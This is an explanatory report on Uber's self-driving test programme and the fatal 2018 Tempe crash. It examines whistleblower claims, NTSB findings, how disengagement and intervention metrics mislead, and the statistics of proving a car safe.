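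A former Tempe driver described much better performance to CityLab, saying the car could go an hour or two without a takeover on the loop where the crash happened. At 30 mph that is 30 to 60 miles, which would be extremely unlikely if drivers there had to take over every three miles. The loop may have been far easier than other routes, or the driver may have remembered only the best stretches. He may also have sometimes failed to take over when he should have, since Uber had dismissed him for using his phone while the car was moving.

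Miller recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85 per cent. He argued that this would not slow development, because the cars were already collecting "more than enough data". ATG had switched to single drivers so that it could run more cars. If Miller was right, it had little need for those extra cars. He also asked for two people in each car, a halt to testing after every crash and an immediate review of even minor incidents.

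The NTSB's findings partly support Miller's complaint that drivers were rarely fired for repeated infractions. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban and dismissed nine of them, though its disciplinary rules called for dismissal. It seldom checked videos of drivers unless someone had reported a problem, so it could have missed others.

The executives did not reply to Miller, though his superior told him the team would look into the problems. Uber said it later included his points in an internal safety review, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

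### How far to trust these accounts

The emails and planning documents from before the crash are the strongest evidence, because hindsight about Herzberg's death could not have influenced them. They are good evidence of what managers asked for, what reasons engineers gave and what Miller told executives, but they can't rule out motives that nobody wrote down.

Miller may have had a reason to be harsh. He was about to leave for another job when he wrote his email, and he later worked at a self-driving truck company led by Levandowski, whom Uber had fired. But Gizmodo reported that The Information checked his claims with 15 former and five current employees. He also wrote the email before the fatal crash, so the crash could not have influenced his criticism.

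Business Insider's unnamed sources are harder to assess. According to its article *'We have screwed up'*, several people had approached the outlet and asked it to investigate, so its seven sources were probably more critical than most of ATG's 1,100 employees. After a death, engineers also had reason to blame managers, and old disagreements about comfort and safety may have seemed clearer in hindsight. Some of the sources may also have spoken to The Information, in which case the two investigations are not fully independent.

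In an internal survey in October 2018, 83 per cent of ATG's employees said it valued safety in developing the technology. But the survey took place seven months after the crash, when ATG was already changing its procedures, so it is weak evidence about 2017.

Meyhofer and Khosrowshahi criticised Business Insider's investigation at a staff meeting. Khosrowshahi said it was not "a true reflection" of what had happened at ATG, but told staff, "We have screwed up." Neither addressed the specific claims about the demonstrations or emergency braking.

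No employee described a specific case of a driver holding back from a necessary takeover to improve the figures. Their accounts make it plausible that pressure raised the averages, but give no way to estimate by how much.

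## What the crash investigation and later critics made of the figures

Six days after the crash, Morris wrote that Uber's cars had been failing more often than competitors' for over a year. The NTSB investigated for 20 months. Its investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's data and obtained ATG's crash records, but its final report gave no figure for miles per intervention.

### ATG's crash log

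ATG's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind and 8 times along the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car. In the remaining two, the test car hit something else. One struck a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and the other hit a parked car when the safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle.

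The log implies a much lower incident rate than Robbie Miller's email, in which he complained of cars "hitting things every 15,000 miles", as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. If ATG's cars kept up their late-2017 pace, they had driven about three million miles by the crash. At Miller's rate, they would have had about 200 incidents over that distance, more than five times as many as the log contains. Templeton's Robohub article gives rough comparison figures for human drivers.

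| Event | Miles per event | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, collisions by Miller's figure | 15,000 | 67 |
| Uber, crashes and incidents in ATG's log | About 80,000 | 12 |
| Human drivers, minor knocks | 100,000 | 10 |
| Human drivers, crashes reported to insurers | 250,000 | 4 |
| Human drivers, crashes reported to police | 500,000 | 2 |

Miller's account and the log could both be accurate. The log covers only autonomous mode, while Miller blamed many of the collisions on safety drivers, who also drove the cars manually. The driver in the Tempe crash had spent 234 hours driving for ATG, only 152 of them in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB. The car that Miller said had driven along a pavement may not have hit anything. But ATG compiled the log itself, and Miller had complained that its managers were slow to review incidents, so some incidents may be missing from it.

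Even a complete log would give little evidence of how well the software drove on its own. Hitting something twice in three million miles would be a good record for a human driver, but people took over from Uber's software every few miles. Being hit from behind also doesn't prove that Uber's car was driving well, since some of the 25 rear-end crashes may have followed needless hard braking. ATG cited that danger when it restricted emergency manoeuvres.

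### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of ATG's main Tempe loop when its radar detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next from the recorded sensor data.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Classified Herzberg as a vehicle, from radar |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object, from lidar (laser ranging) |
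| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began the one-second delay on emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
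| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of Herzberg moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

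The 50,000 trips round this loop would make up nearly a fifth of all ATG's miles if every trip was a full lap. (The NTSB wrote only "thousands of times" in a background report.) Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and ATG trained them for it. Yet the software's design did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. A takeover for a person in the road and a takeover for a clumsy lane change each add one to the intervention count, so engineers could not have told from the average which problem was more urgent.

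ATG later ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. According to ATG, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. ATG ran this test itself and knew what the software would face, so the result shows engineers could fix this fault but doesn't show that the new software was safe in general.

### Whom the NTSB blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. Records show that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The driver told investigators that ATG's tablet had been the distraction, but the tablet recorded no input near the time of the crash. Video shows the driver looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two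 to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB also blamed ATG for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. ATG had no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, though he had no experience in safety management.

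The NTSB found that ATG had added to the risk by switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo. The NTSB also listed as factors Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

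Complacency also makes intervention figures harder to interpret. The NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. As a car improves, its driver will probably miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes, so the average distance between interventions will rise faster than the car's driving improves. The driver in the Tempe crash had completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

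Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that ATG had dropped the second employee partly because "everything was going so well". That explanation is hard to reconcile with Miller's email or the missed 13-mile target, and ATG gave other reasons for the change.

### Counting the fatal trip

The last part of the fatal trip was better than Uber's average in miles per intervention. In the 19 minutes before impact, the driver intervened only once, grabbing the wheel at the last moment. The car's last 11.2-mile lap took about 23.5 minutes, an average of about 29 mph, so the car covered about 9 miles in those 19 minutes. That is at least three times the one to three miles per intervention in Miller's email.

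The count would have risen by one intervention even if the driver had braked three seconds before impact and Herzberg had lived. A count of critical interventions would have separated this takeover from routine ones, but it would still have treated a rescue and a death the same.

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A rule that counted only failures the car itself detected would therefore have counted none. California's rule also covers takeovers needed for safety, but these happen only if the driver notices the danger.

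On the previous lap, the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of Mill Avenue. At 45 mph, a car travels a third of a mile in that time. That distance counted as successful autonomous driving even though nobody was watching the road. If a car needs help every 3 miles and its driver misses a third of those cases, the company will record 4.5 miles per intervention.

Templeton proposed in Robohub that engineers grade takeovers by replaying each one in simulation. The grades would range from needless worry by the driver, through mistakes that would have harmed nobody, to collisions. Engineers would then grade the collisions by severity, from a light touch to a death. Takeovers would no longer all count equally, but the method would not catch near misses in which the driver never took over unless engineers also searched the recordings for them.

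### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Deaths are too rare for a test programme to measure their rate. If they happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. A fleet without a death must therefore drive about 3/*r* miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no worse than *r*. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the US average in the 2010s, that is about 275 million miles.

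Uber's cars had driven about 1 per cent of that distance. At 70,000 miles a week, they would have needed about 75 years to drive the rest. One death during the driving raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

RAND, an American research organisation, argued in general terms that the mileage needed for statistical certainty is impractical. Templeton noted in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a post on his blog Brad Ideas, that some people had concluded that companies should delay deployment until someone finds another form of proof. He favoured faster development because he expected the cars to save many lives. The NTSB instead told the US transport department that road testing "cannot serve to demonstrate safety" and that companies should define what makes a system safe before they begin testing.

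Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that test fleets drive so little that no reasonable programme should have a death at all. At the average death rate for human drivers, a fleet that drives three million miles has about a 3 per cent chance of at least one death.

That makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but one death can't establish a rate. The 95 per cent range for Uber's cars runs from about 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, or from slightly below the human average to about 170 times it. People calculated Uber's rate because the crash had happened, which also makes the result look more significant than it is. The NTSB's account of how the software and the supervision failed is much stronger evidence against Uber than the death rate.

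### Uber's second thoughts about its measures

In November 2018 Uber published a 70-page safety report to help it win approval to restart testing, according to AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*. Templeton reviewed the report in Brad Ideas' *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* and noted that Uber now agreed bad measures, such as raw disengagement counts, can reward the wrong behaviour. The NTSB reported that ATG's internal audit had similarly recommended revising how the company measured safety drivers' performance, to encourage safety and attentiveness.

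Uber had started looking for better measures of safety before the crash, though it also had a clear interest in sounding reformed. RAND (2018) wrote that ATG asked it in the summer of 2017 to help with a framework for measuring safety. The framework separates "leading" measures, such as how well a car obeys traffic laws, from "lagging" ones, such as collisions. Uber's report cited this work and called for "tractable, credible metrics" but did not set out its own method, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018).

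Koopman called Uber's documents perhaps the most thorough that any developer had published. But he saw no plan for proving the cars safe other than driving them until failures became rare enough, and he thought many other companies had the same problem. He also wanted every company to publish how often its safety drivers became distracted. That information would help outsiders tell whether a rising average came from better software or less watchful drivers. ATG could collect it when it resumed testing in December 2018, because its cars had cameras that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds.

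### Miller's study and the case for taking low figures seriously

In April 2019 Miller published a study comparing crash data from California with a large research project on human driving. He concluded that self-driving test cars were involved in more injuries per mile than the average motorist with a few years' experience, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower*. That rate includes crashes caused by other drivers, which can be most of the total, judging by ATG's log. Miller was also chief safety officer at Pronto, Levandowski's truck company, which he praised in the study.

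Miller's criticism of miles per disengagement doesn't depend on the injury comparison. He said companies used "absurd definitions" to leave out thousands of safety-related takeovers, which made companies that reported honestly look worse. He also said the measure encouraged drivers not to take over in unsafe situations. The NTSB cited a 2019 paper by Koopman and Osyk on a similar danger in the software. A developer could report fewer disengagements by making its system slower to disengage, which would leave a smaller safety margin, while a cautious developer would report more.

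Yet a year earlier, Miller had warned Uber's executives that drivers were taking over every one to three miles. The two positions are compatible, because a very low average distance between takeovers is stronger evidence of how well a car drives than a high one. A company can reach thousands of miles per disengagement through good software, a narrow definition of disengagement or inattentive drivers. If its cars need help every 3 miles, they could match the human rate of one minor collision per 100,000 miles only if no more than one takeover in about 33,000 prevented a collision. Given Miller's count of a near miss every 100 miles, they could match it only if no more than one near miss in 1,000 would have been a collision without the driver.

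Templeton explained in Robohub that test software often disengages when an internal check fails, though a finished product would usually handle the problem and carry on. Cautious programming therefore partly explains some low averages, probably including Uber's in California. But Miller wrote of drivers having to take control, and cars that needed this so often clearly required close and constant supervision, which the NTSB found ATG was not ensuring.

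### What companies and regulators measure now

California's 2026 rules cover other events instead of disengagements. These events still need careful definitions, but a car's instruments can record some of them, such as hard braking, even if no one is watching the road.

Uber now carries passengers and deliveries in other companies' self-driving vehicles. Uber's *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025) set out a framework for assessing those companies. Its first component is organisational safety, the area in which the NTSB had found ATG most deficient. In a white paper the next year, Uber (2026) still listed how to measure safety "in a way the public can trust" among the important questions about self-driving cars.

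When nobody is in the driver's seat, there are no takeovers by a safety driver to count, so crashes per million miles become the more natural measure. In October 2020, Waymo published an analysis of its record on Arizona's public roads and a description of how it decides that a car is ready (*Sharing our safety framework*, 2020). Crash rates still have to be compared fairly with those of human drivers, many of whose minor crashes go unreported, but measuring them takes far less driving than measuring death rates. By Templeton's figures for human drivers, a fleet with no police-reported crashes could show after 1.5 million miles that its crash rate was no worse than average, but it would need 240 million miles to show the same for deaths.
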